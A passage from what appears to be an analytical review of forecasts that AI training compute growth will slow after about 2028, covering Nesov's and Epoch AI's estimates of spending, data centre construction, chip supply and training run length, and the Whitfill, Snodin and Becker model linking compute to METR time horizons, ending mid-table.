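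The share of chips used in a single training run can't rise forever. Once it levelled off, the reader expected chip production to grow by a factor of 1.3 a year and chip performance by 1.2, so training compute would grow by a factor of 1.56 a year. The slowdown would then be 2.8-fold, and the second 2,000-fold increase would be complete by 2045.

Nesov doubted that one company's share of the world's chips was meaningful but reached a similar answer from company budgets. The largest projects of the dot-com boom, at Global Crossing and Level 3 Communications, cost $19 to $26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, a hyperscaler could afford about $80 billion a year, or three to four times as much. If budgets tripled again by 2050 and a training system used two years of a company's capex, the leading system could cost $840 billion. Spending on the largest system would then grow by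 a factor of about 1.1 a year, and compute by a factor of about 1.55. Both agreed that 2045 was roughly plausible.

The $80 billion figure was soon out of date. Amazon's 2026 budget is about ten times the cost of the largest dot-com projects. If another tenfold increase followed, compute would grow 1.6 times a year and the second increase would end in about 2044. A much larger budget therefore moves that date by only a year or two. Nesov expected a painful fall in spending in the early 2030s, then a faster recovery from a lower level, rather than smooth growth.

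Another reader thought chips might become unusually cheap before 2030 because Nvidia's profit margins would mostly disappear, which could cut the cost of a data centre by 30 to 60 percent. Nesov accepted 60 percent as an upper limit. An H100 system cost about $49,000 per chip, including $34,000 for servers, so even if 90 percent of the server price were profit, removing it would save about $31,000. A 60 percent cut would buy about two and a half times as much compute for the same money, equivalent to 2.8 years of growth at the slower rate. In a later comment, Nesov put Nvidia's margin at only about 25 percent of a data centre's cost. Removing that would be equivalent to less than a year of growth.

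If the margins shrank before 2029, the slowdown would be sharper, because companies would buy more compute during the boom. Longer training runs would have the same effect if they came that early. Nesov expected companies to train for longer once their training systems stopped growing so fast, and going from three and a half months to nine would be worth another 2.8 years. But Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months and projects that runs will reach that length around 2027, so developers may have used up this gain before spending stops growing.

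### If chips improve only while spending grows

Margins and the length of training runs can shift the date by a few years. The rate of chip improvement matters far more, because almost all growth in compute after the slowdown depends on it. A reader objected that this rate probably depends on spending as well. Chipmakers have needed ever more research to keep improving their products, and they pay for it out of sales. If AI companies stopped increasing their purchases, chipmakers' research budgets would stop growing too, and efficiency improvements could fall close to zero.

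Nesov agreed that this would make the slowdown worse but did not think it was inevitable. Price-performance has improved for decades even as the technical reasons changed, and people have always found it hard to predict the next advance. New chip technology also takes many years to develop, so research paid for by the boom of 2022 to 2030 could still produce better chips in the 2030s. The reader also raised the possibility that sales of phones and other devices would pay for enough research.

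If price-performance improved 1.2 times a year instead of 1.4, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 42 years, and at 1.1 times a year it would take 80. If that improvement depends even partly on spending, the delay would therefore outweigh all the optimistic factors that readers proposed.

Even without this effect, 1.4 may be too high. The reader who had counted chips also estimated the long-run rate from its parts. They expected performance per square millimetre to improve 1.25 times a year until 2045 and manufacturing to become 5 percent cheaper each year, which together give only 1.31 times a year. The reader raised this to about 1.4 by adding a fourfold one-time gain from lower Nvidia margins, but if margins are only a quarter of the cost of a data centre, the gain can't be more than 1.33-fold. With that correction, the rate is about 1.33, and the second increase takes 26 or 27 years.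 Nesov thought that nobody could reconstruct the trend from such details this far ahead, and that cheaper buildings, cooling and networking could make up for slower progress in chips.

### The lag, and the chance of a breakthrough

A reader who agreed with the main argument expected that if growth in compute slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. Companies need time to learn how to run much larger training jobs, and researchers can keep finding better algorithms for a while with the same computers. The reader guessed, with low confidence, that if AI companies immediately stopped adding computers and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its speed.

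Nesov concludes that if AI has not become transformative by the time of the slowdown, the chance of its doing so in any given year falls. This assumes that AI becomes transformative when it crosses some threshold of capability, and that nobody knows how much compute this takes. While compute grows quickly, each year covers a wide range of possible thresholds, but after the slowdown each year covers a much narrower range.

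Nesov's *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (2026) gives a 50 percent chance that AI will begin improving itself very rapidly by 2032. Spread evenly over six years, that is about 11 percent a year. If the chance depends only on how many times compute doubles, a 3.8-fold slowdown in compute growth would reduce it to 3 percent a year. The chance of rapid self-improvement beginning in the decade after 2032 would then be 26 percent, compared with 69 percent if compute kept growing at the old rate. In Cotra's forecast, the yearly chance also falls steeply after the spending boom ends.

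These percentages depend on the assumption that breakthroughs come from compute. If half of the yearly chance came from new ideas that researchers could have at any time, the chance would fall from 11 to 7 percent, not to 3. Nesov allows that a breakthrough could come at any moment, and that the models of 2028 to 2032 might find useful ideas that people have missed. But he expects the easiest of these discoveries to follow soon after each increase in compute, so they would also be concentrated before the slowdown.

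Better algorithms would soften this slowdown, just as they would soften Cotra's cap. If they kept tripling effective compute every year, the growth of effective compute would become only 1.6 times slower. Nesov thinks that such calculations exaggerate long-run progress, because many algorithmic gains apply only to the models of a particular period and don't multiply. In Nesov's analogy, a farm that grows ten times more apples one year, ten times more oranges the next and ten times more pears the year after does not end up with a thousand times more fruit. A reader replied that many of the best-known improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, have kept their advantage at larger scales. This seems true of the most important ones, but it doesn't show what fraction of the measured gains they make up.

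### Nesov's 2026 revisions

*Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, also from 2026, replaces the single growth rate with a projection for each year. It covers pretraining, the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text and other data. Each projection is for that year's models, which typically train on computers available late in the previous year.

| Model year | Power used for pretraining | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth on previous year |
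|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 MW | 2.1 × 10^25 | |
| 2024 | 50 MW | 2 × 10^26 | 9.5 times |
| 2025 | 150 MW | 6 × 10^26 | 3.0 times |
| 2026 | 300 MW | 1.3 × 10^27 | 2.2 times |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10^27 | 4.6 times |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10^28 | 3.3 times |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10^28 | 4.0 times |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1 × 10^29 | 1.3 times |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10^29 | 2.2 times |

Training compute grows almost fourfold a year until 2029, then about 1.7 times a year until 2031. By the logarithmic measure, this 2.7-fold slowdown is milder than the one in the 2025 post, but two uneven years are weak evidence.

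Part of the growth comes from a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise. The 2025 post counted 16-bit operations, but the new projection counts 8-bit operations from the 2024 models onwards. Nvidia's Rubin chips can do 4.4 times as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, whereas for earlier chips the ratio was 2. The 2029 model's 8 × 10^28 operations would be only about 1.8 × 10^28 at 16-bit precision, well below the 5 × 10^28 that Nesov had projected for the 2028 system. The new forecast is therefore higher than the old one only if 8-bit arithmetic works well for the largest models.

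Nesov estimates a similar slowdown in the growth of model size, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest practical models had about 2 trillion parameters in 2025 and 20 trillion in 2026. Nesov expects 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032. The first tenfold increase took one year, the next would take two, and the one after that four.

Nesov's explanation for the slowdown has also changed, from companies running out of money in *Slowdown After 2028* to companies running out of chips and skilled workers in *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*. Chipmakers print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and the world's supply of these doesn't double every year. The compute added each year would therefore stop growing exponentially from about 2028. Total compute would still rise quickly until about 2032, when companies would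 be retiring old chips almost as fast as they installed new ones.

A reader answered that chip factories would expand to avoid another shortage, and that Google and Chinese companies would supply more chips of their own. Nesov replied that transistors no longer shrink much and that newer manufacturing processes use the EUV machines for more steps on each wafer. If that is right, the computing power produced worldwide each year may grow little faster than the number of machines. That would be hard to reconcile with price-performance improving 1.4 times a year on flat spending, so Nesov's newer view is closer to that of the readers who thought the original estimate too optimistic about chips.

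Nesov put the largest training system of 2031 at about 10 GW and calculated that a thousandfold increase would take 10,000 GW. In the discussion of *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, Nesov wrote that this was "not even close to being a matter of spending". It would also be unaffordable, since at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt it would cost $380 trillion, more than three times current annual world output. Nesov thinks such an increase would have to wait until AI-run robots could build more robots and factories, perhaps between 2044 and 2050.

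Up to 2030, the projection seems affordable. Nesov expects a leading AI company to have 28 GW for its own use at the end of 2029 and 40 GW a year later. At the same $38 billion per gigawatt, the extra 12 GW would cost about $460 billion, or a little over 0.3 percent of world output in 2030. Two companies could each spend this much without coming near a ceiling of 2 percent, as long as everyone else's spending was low enough.

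### How the projections compare with real sites

Nesov assumes that 2026 models trained on the equivalent of 200,000 H100s, about the size of xAI's Colossus in March 2025. Nesov uses Abilene as the example for 2027 models, and now counts it at 800,000 compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. Each Blackwell chip contains two, so that count equals 400,000 chips, the bottom of the range in the 2025 post.

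The companies' total capacity also seems to be growing roughly as Nesov expects. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had 1.9 GW in 2025 and forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, in line with Nesov's estimate of 10 GW for a leading company by the end of that year. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026, above Nesov's 3 to 4 GW. Nesov says a similar estimate for Anthropic is this high because it includes computers that cloud companies use to serve Anthropic's models to their own customers.

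The projections for 2028 are harder to match to a single site. The $140 billion of hardware in the 2025 post would need about 5 GW, and Nesov noted at the time that companies were not talking enough about sites of that size. Nesov thought a 2 GW site was more likely in 2028, with 5 GW sites following between 2029 and 2031. Meta's 2 GW Hyperion site, which the company will rent from 2029, fits this lower estimate. A 2028 model that used 3 GW would therefore probably have to train at several sites at once, unless a company finishes a larger site in time.

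## Epoch AI's estimates of construction delays and unused room for training

In Nesov's first estimate, growth in training compute slows when companies can no longer pay for larger systems. It could slow sooner because larger data centres and chip factories take longer to build, or later because even the largest AI companies use a modest share of the world's computing power and put only a small share of their own into final training runs.

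### Why a trillion-dollar cluster might take until 2035

In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that the slowdown would come earlier. The hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus cost nearly $10 billion, so a system a thousand times larger would cost at least $10 trillion, and nobody could know in advance whether it would earn that back. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expected investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, then see what the resulting products earned before deciding on the next increase.

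How long they wait depends on the lead time, which runs from planning a new model to releasing it. Edelman and Ho estimated how it rises with a company's investment in compute:

| What limits growth | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
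| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From the first row to the last, investment rises about ten-thousandfold and the lead time rises by four to five years, or roughly one year for each tenfold increase in investment.

Edelman and Ho then applied this to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that rate, it would have $1 trillion worth in late 2030, after ln(66.7)/ln(2.2) ≈ 5.3 years. With longer lead times, they put the date at around 2035.

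Adding one year per tenfold increase isn't enough to move the date from 2030 to 2035, because growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases. The delays have to accumulate. If each tenfold increase takes its usual 2.9 years plus the lead time for projects of that size (two years for the first increase and three for the second), the first takes 4.9 years and the remaining 6.7-fold increase takes another 4.9, which gives 2035. On this reading, the value of OpenAI's compute grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year on average instead of 2.2.

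Edelman and Ho had doubts about the size of the effect. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, although a data centre of that size usually takes one to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could pay to speed up construction. Investors might not have to wait for a product if tests of a model became a good way to predict its earnings. Edelman and Ho thought lead times might rise only half as much as they had assumed. If the total delay also halved, the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in about 2033.

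### How the model compares with 2026

OpenAI's spending has grown faster than either version of the forecast. Starting from $15 billion in mid-2025, spending would reach $33 billion by mid-2026 if it grew 2.2 times a year, or about $24 billion on the path with delays. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

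OpenAI's plans for later years look more like the slower path. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes a presentation in which OpenAI projected spending $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. If it spends $50 billion of that in 2026 and spending then grows at a steady rate, each year's spending is about 1.6 times the previous year's and reaches $366 billion in 2030. However, the slower growth may be due to money as much as to construction time.

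The forecast also depends on what a "trillion-dollar cluster" means. Edelman and Ho took their growth rate from OpenAI's yearly compute bill, which is mostly rent and much smaller than the cost of building the data centres. A trillion dollars would build about 26 GW at $38 billion per gigawatt. If OpenAI has 12 GW at the end of 2027, in line with its own forecast, and then expands 1.6 times a year, it will use 26 GW by the middle of 2029. The slower path therefore reaches a trillion dollars in construction cost before the date Edelman and Ho gave for the faster one.

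Individual sites have been built at least as quickly as the model assumed. Edelman and Ho cited plans for 1.2 GW at Abilene in 2026, two years after construction began. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the site at 824 MW in November, counting only power for computing equipment. With cooling and other overheads, that is probably 1.0 to 1.15 GW. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion to be complete in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now projects completion in 2028. xAI's Colossus 2 went from nothing in February 2025 to 946 MW in June 2026.

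The largest AI data center looks likely to grow more slowly over the next few years. Epoch AI found that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is a factor of 2.3 a year. The current record is 1,037 MW, held by a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic. The largest site on Epoch AI's list for mid-2028 is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW. That is 2.2 times the current record, which implies growth by a factor of only 1.6 a year. Since chips do about 40 percent more computing per watt each year, the computing power of the largest site would grow by a factor of about 2.3 a year. By Epoch AI's count, that computing power had been growing by a factor of 3.3 a year until June 2026, doubling every seven months.

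This comparison probably exaggerates the slowdown, because Epoch AI lists a planned site only after construction has started. A company that builds as fast as xAI could begin construction in 2027 and still set a record in 2028. Companies are planning larger sites. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from SoftBank's energy company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

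### Power, chip factories and cancelled projects

Growth in capacity slows while lead times are getting longer, or when investors wait for one project's results before they pay for the next. A long lead time alone doesn't slow growth, because if every site takes three years and companies order three years ahead, capacity grows as fast as orders do.

Electricity is probably the main reason for longer lead times at large sites. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models the costs and revenues of data centres and finds that the wait for power matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* puts the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years. Introl is not a neutral source, since it sells services to data-centre builders, but its figure fits the two to three years in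 Edelman and Ho's table. Some developers generate their own electricity to avoid waiting for a grid connection. According to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026), the largest projects proposed in the first half of 2026 would run entirely off the grid.

The research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 data center projects due in 2026, totaling 16 GW, and expected delays at 30 to 50 percent of them, as Hiar (2026) reported in *Data center construction delays grow*. By February, builders had started on only 5 GW, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). But even if half of the planned capacity were delayed past the end of the year, 2026 would add about a third more than 2025, when a record of nearly 6 GW opened.

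Chip factories take longer still to build. At Nesov's figure of $55,000 for a Blackwell chip with its share of servers and networking, a $300 billion investment in compute buys about 5.5 million chips, equivalent to 14 million H100s. Edelman and Ho thought such an investment might require tens or hundreds of millions of chips, far more than existing factories could make, but that number looks too high. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 to the equivalent of 20 million H100s, so chipmakers sold the equivalent of about 13 million H100s that year.

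One company could therefore assemble such a cluster without any new factories, but only by taking a year's output at the 2025 level. For the rest of the industry to grow too, chipmakers will need more factories. A factory they plan at the end of 2026 would probably not open until 2031, so decisions they have already made largely determine how many chips AI companies can buy before then.

Local opposition has also begun to stop projects. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that opponents stopped at least 25 American projects in 2025, up from six in 2024. The 25 would have used at least 4.7 GW. Larger numbers have followed:

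- In the first quarter of 2026, opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026).
- In the second quarter they blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).
- In the third quarter, developers halted an estimated $64 billion of planned investment, according to McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*.

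EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) puts cancellations in 2026 at $260 billion or more. The three quarterly figures add up to $262 billion, so the total may well include projects that are only delayed. If the money would have been spent over four years, the loss is about $65 billion a year, or 11 percent of what Goldman Sachs expects the US to invest in AI in 2026. Spending that grows 50 percent a year would make up an 11 percent loss in three or four months.

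Some of the lost capacity also moves to another owner or another place. OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, and Epoch AI now lists Microsoft as the owner. According to Uptime Institute, North America's share of newly proposed power fell from 80 percent in 2025 to 64 percent in the first half of 2026, while the share in Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose.

Opposition to data centres could matter more from 2028. Most projects due in 2027 are already under way, but EconoTimes reports that later ones face greater regulatory risk. New York has introduced the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, and in November 2026 American voters approved dozens of local measures to limit AI infrastructure. Two days after the vote, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of its data centres' electricity and grid upgrades, and to use less power when demand is high (Deutscher,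 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). Such promises might win over some communities, but permits for sites due in 2028 or later will probably take longer, and delays of this kind slow growth.

### OpenAI's share of the world's compute

Training compute can keep growing quickly for a while even if construction slows, as long as the largest runs use a growing share of total compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The range comes mainly from uncertainty about how long buyers take to install their chips. If installation takes one quarter, the world had the equivalent of 16 million H100s in operation; if it takes two, the figure was 12 million.

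Epoch AI's estimates from September 2026 allow the same calculation for five companies:

| AI developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 (90% interval) | Share of working AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 6–8% |
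| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 4–5% |
| All five | 6.13 million | 38–51% |

OpenAI alone could in principle raise its share fivefold, but the five companies together could not triple theirs. If each quadrupled its compute every year while the world total tripled, they would be using every AI chip in the world at some point between spring 2028 and spring 2029. They would have to slow down before then because other companies also need chips.

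AI companies already take computing capacity from one another. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, from SpaceXAI. Google DeepMind uses perhaps 40 percent of Google's chips and could ask for more, but about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud division, which has promised much of it to Anthropic.

Each company also has room to use more of its own compute for final training runs. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development, and the other half to serving customers. If final training runs took a tenth of R&D compute, as they did in 2024, they used 5 percent of OpenAI's compute and between 0.5 and 0.8 percent of the world's.

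The estimate of a tenth is rough. Epoch AI compared reports of OpenAI's 2024 compute bill with its own estimates of what it cost to train the models released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. MiniMax's higher share comes largely from one family of video models, and without them Denain and Wu put it at 12 percent instead of 23. These figures are shares of spending, and final runs make up a larger share of the calculations because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix errors or wait for results.

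### What a fivefold rise in share is worth

Suppose a company raises the share of its R&D compute that goes to final runs from 10 to 50 percent. If total compute grows by a factor *t* each year and the company wants training compute to grow by a factor *g*, it can keep this up for

T = ln(5) / [ln(g) − ln(t)]

| Growth in total compute | Training compute grows 4 times a year | Training compute grows 5 times a year |
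|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 5.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 2.5 times a year | 3.4 years | 2.3 years |
| 2 times a year | 2.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 1.5 times a year | 1.6 years | 1.3 years |

So if total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the company can keep growing training compute fivefold a year for another 2.3 years. The room runs out sooner when total compute grows slowly, which is also when the company needs it most. Once it runs out, training compute can grow no faster than total compute, and the slowdown may be abrupt. Edelman and Ho expected companies to sustain fivefold growth for another one or two years, which agrees with the lower rows of the table.

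This could cancel out most of the construction delay, at least for the largest runs. The delay from 2030 to 2035 is measured in dollars, and the delay in compute is shorter because chips keep improving. If price-performance improves 1.4 times a year, OpenAI's compute would grow 3.1 times a year without the construction delays and about 2.1 times with them. With the delays, it would reach the level otherwise expected in late 2030 about two and a half years later. A fivefold rise in share equals 2.2 years of growth at the slower rate.

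Raising final training runs from 10 to 50 percent of R&D compute leaves room for fewer experiments, because the share for everything else falls from 90 to 50 percent. If compute grows 2.1 times a year, the company's experiments return to their old scale in about nine months. That seems a short delay, but OpenAI made the opposite choice with GPT-5 and may do so again.

Some companies also have room for larger training runs within a single cluster. In a 2025 conversation, Sevilla and Edelman, both of Epoch AI, estimated that xAI trained Grok 3 on about 80,000 chips, at a site that then had between 100,000 and 200,000. They thought the largest run of 2030 would use about 10^29 FLOP, a thousand times more than runs at the time of the conversation. But Edelman expected growth in compute to slow to between 2.5- and 3-fold a year, which would multiply compute only 100- to 240-fold in five years.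 For the largest run to grow a thousandfold, its share of compute would also have to rise four- to tenfold, or the slowdown would have to come later.

### Why training runs stop getting longer near nine months

Companies have also increased training compute by making their runs about 1.4 times longer each year. But if a company wants a model by a certain date, a longer run has to start earlier, with older chips and algorithms.

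Suppose a run lasts *T* years, and chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *r*. A run that starts *T* years before the release date misses the improvements made since then, so its effective compute is proportional to

T × e^(−rT)

This is largest when T = 1/r. Epoch AI uses algorithmic progress of 3 times a year and price-performance growth of 1.35 times a year, so *r* is ln(3) + ln(1.35), or 1.40. The best length is therefore 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, partly because algorithmic progress could be from 2 to 6 times a year.

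| Length of run | Effective compute, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 16 months | 79% |

Most of the gain comes in the first six months. Going from 6 to 8.6 months takes 43 percent more chip time and adds only 6 percent to effective compute. Edelman thought three to six months was a reasonable length in practice, because a company still needs time after training to turn the model into a product.

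On the present trend, the longest training runs will reach 8.6 months in May 2027, though the uncertainty interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow 3.6 times a year instead of 5, unless companies used more chips for each run.

The limit can rise, however. Engineers can add new chips to a run that has already started, and if better algorithms were the only reason to delay a run, the best length would be 10.9 months. If research slowed so that algorithms improved by a factor of 1.7 a year instead of 3, the best length would be about 14 months. A general slowdown would therefore make longer runs worthwhile again, but going from 8.6 to 14 months would add only about as much training compute as eight months of growth at 2.1 times a year.

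## The Whitfill, Snodin and Becker model of slower capability growth

Longer training runs and a larger share of the world's chips can delay a slowdown in the growth of training compute by a few years. After that, the effect on AI depends on how much each increase in compute improves capability. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive that halving the growth rate of a company's R&D compute also halves the growth rate of its models' time horizon, so the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

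Growth rates in this rule are again logarithmic, so halving growth of 4 times a year gives 2 times a year.

### What the time horizon measures

The time horizon comes from METR, a research group that tests frontier models. METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has a model attempt each task about six times. It fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50 percent chance of success. The 80 percent horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

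METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against overinterpreting time horizons. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve unclear goals and other people. The people METR times also know less about each task than an employee who does similar work every day. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

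Whitfill and colleagues build their model on two facts. From 2019 to 2025 the 50 percent horizon doubled about every 7 months, or grew 3.3-fold a year, and R&D compute also grew at a constant rate. They calculated compute from an estimate of OpenAI's R&D spending from 2018 to 2025, based on its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. Converting dollars into FLOP required some guesswork about which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how heavily it used them. On a logarithmic chart, both series are roughly straight lines with nearly the same slope.

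### From compute to time horizon

The model has four main variables:

- *Y* is the 50 percent time horizon, in minutes.
- *C* is training compute, in FLOP.
- *E* is experimental compute, the part of R&D compute that goes to experiments instead of training runs.
- *A* is a multiplier for better algorithms, so that *A* × *C* is effective compute.

The time horizon depends only on effective compute:

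Y = F(A × C)

Let ε be the elasticity of the horizon with respect to compute, meaning the percentage by which *Y* rises when *C* rises by 1 percent and algorithms stay the same. Better algorithms multiply compute, so they have the same effect as more of it:

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

The next step explains where better algorithms come from. Whitfill and colleagues borrow an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

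dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much additional experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experiments raise this rate, and past discoveries lower it. The rate settles where the two effects cancel out:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

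In this model, algorithmic progress would gradually fade to nothing if experimental compute stopped growing. Better algorithms therefore can't make up for a slowdown in compute, whereas they could in the calculations about Cotra's cap, which held the rate of algorithmic progress fixed.

If training and experiments keep their shares of R&D compute, both grow at the same rate as the total. Substituting this into the equation for *Y* gives

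growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

The horizon and R&D compute both grew at constant rates in the past, so ε must have been constant. If ε stays constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Together, these values imply that a 1 percent rise in R&D compute eventually lengthens the horizon by 0.89 percent. The near-equal slopes of OpenAI's two trends imply a similar figure, close to 1, which is encouraging because ε came from a separate test on other companies' models.

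The two trends can't show that compute caused the longer horizons, because OpenAI's staff also grew roughly exponentially over those years and the horizon would look proportional to staff as well. The causal claim depends on the model's equations. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that treating compute as the only input to research is contestable, and that it rules out AI systems speeding up progress by taking over the work of human researchers.

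### The test on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5

If ε is constant, models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when horizon is plotted against compute, both on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes.

The fit used 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of training compute. Each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, but all shared one slope. That slope explained 90.6 percent of the remaining variation. The largest models fell somewhat below the fitted line.

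One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text. Ideally, a larger model should be trained on more text, so the sizes did not all use their compute equally efficiently. To correct for this, the researchers used a standard formula to estimate how well each model had learned to predict its training text, then calculated the least compute that could have achieved the same result. With the adjusted figures, R² rose to 0.949.

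Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive, and it has several weaknesses. They inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They measured Llama on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does. The 30 points also include the same few models on several benchmarks, so they provide less evidence than 30 independent points would.

A more serious problem is that the test checks only how the horizon responds to training compute. It does not test the other half of the model, in which algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, and most of the disagreement about a slowdown concerns that half. The AI models tested also have much shorter horizons than those in the forecasts. GPT-4o, a leading model from the same year, had a horizon of less than ten minutes, while the forecasts concern tasks that take weeks or months.

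The same elasticity gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. With ε at 0.454, doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute. A 7-month doubling time therefore requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year. Growth in training compute provides part of this, and better algorithms have to provide the rest. Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year, close to earlier estimates, but their 95 percent interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

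### Forecasts under OpenAI's projected compute

To forecast the horizon, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending plans as of September 2025 and assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028, then more slowly. For the years after 2030, they assumed that compute would keep growing at the final year's rate.

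The delays depend on the length of the task and on how reliably a model has to complete it:

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50 percent reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50 percent reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80 percent reliability | 7 years |

Harder milestones slip further because more of the doublings they need come after the slowdown. If *N* doublings remain when compute growth slows, then

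delay = N × (slow doubling time − fast doubling time)

Lengthening the horizon from a 40-hour working week to a 167-hour working month takes about two doublings and adds two years to the delay. Each doubling after the slowdown begins therefore takes roughly a year longer, or about 19 months instead of 7. These figures are approximate because the published delays are in whole years. The 80 percent horizon is several times shorter than the 50 percent horizon when the slowdown begins, so it needs more doublings to reach the same length.

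Whitfill and colleagues also fitted a curve that lets ε fall as compute rises, so that each increase in compute can achieve less than the last. This raised R² from 0.949 to 0.972 and lengthened the delay for one-week tasks from 2 years to 7.

For example, if ε fell from 0.454 to 0.3, doubling the horizon would take ten times as much effective compute instead of 4.6 times as much, and each doubling would take about 1.5 times as long. That would add three to four months to a 7-month doubling, but 13 months to a 26-month one. Whitfill and colleagues therefore call their main forecast a lower bound on the delay if returns are diminishing, and an upper bound if they are increasing. But a falling ε is hard to reconcile with METR's trend, which should have bent downwards by now unless something offset the fall.

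OpenAI's plans have since become more ambitious. Its July 2026 projections imply that spending grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year until 2030, so compute would grow by a factor of 2.2 a year if price-performance improves at its usual rate. If research keeps the same share of compute, the model gives a doubling time of about 11 months instead of 7.

### How much longer each doubling would take

For any slowdown, the model multiplies the doubling time by the ratio of the old and new logarithmic growth rates of R&D compute. Suppose compute growth falls from 3.5 times a year to 1.4, the rate that better chips alone would provide:

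ln(3.5) / ln(1.4) = 1.253 / 0.336 ≈ 3.7

A 7-month doubling time becomes about 26 months. METR's latest figure of 3.6 months becomes about 13. The ratio is almost the same as in Nesov's estimate, which also ends with compute growing 1.4 times a year. Milder slowdowns give these results:

| Growth in R&D compute | Doubling time, starting from 7 months | Doubling time, starting from 3.6 months |
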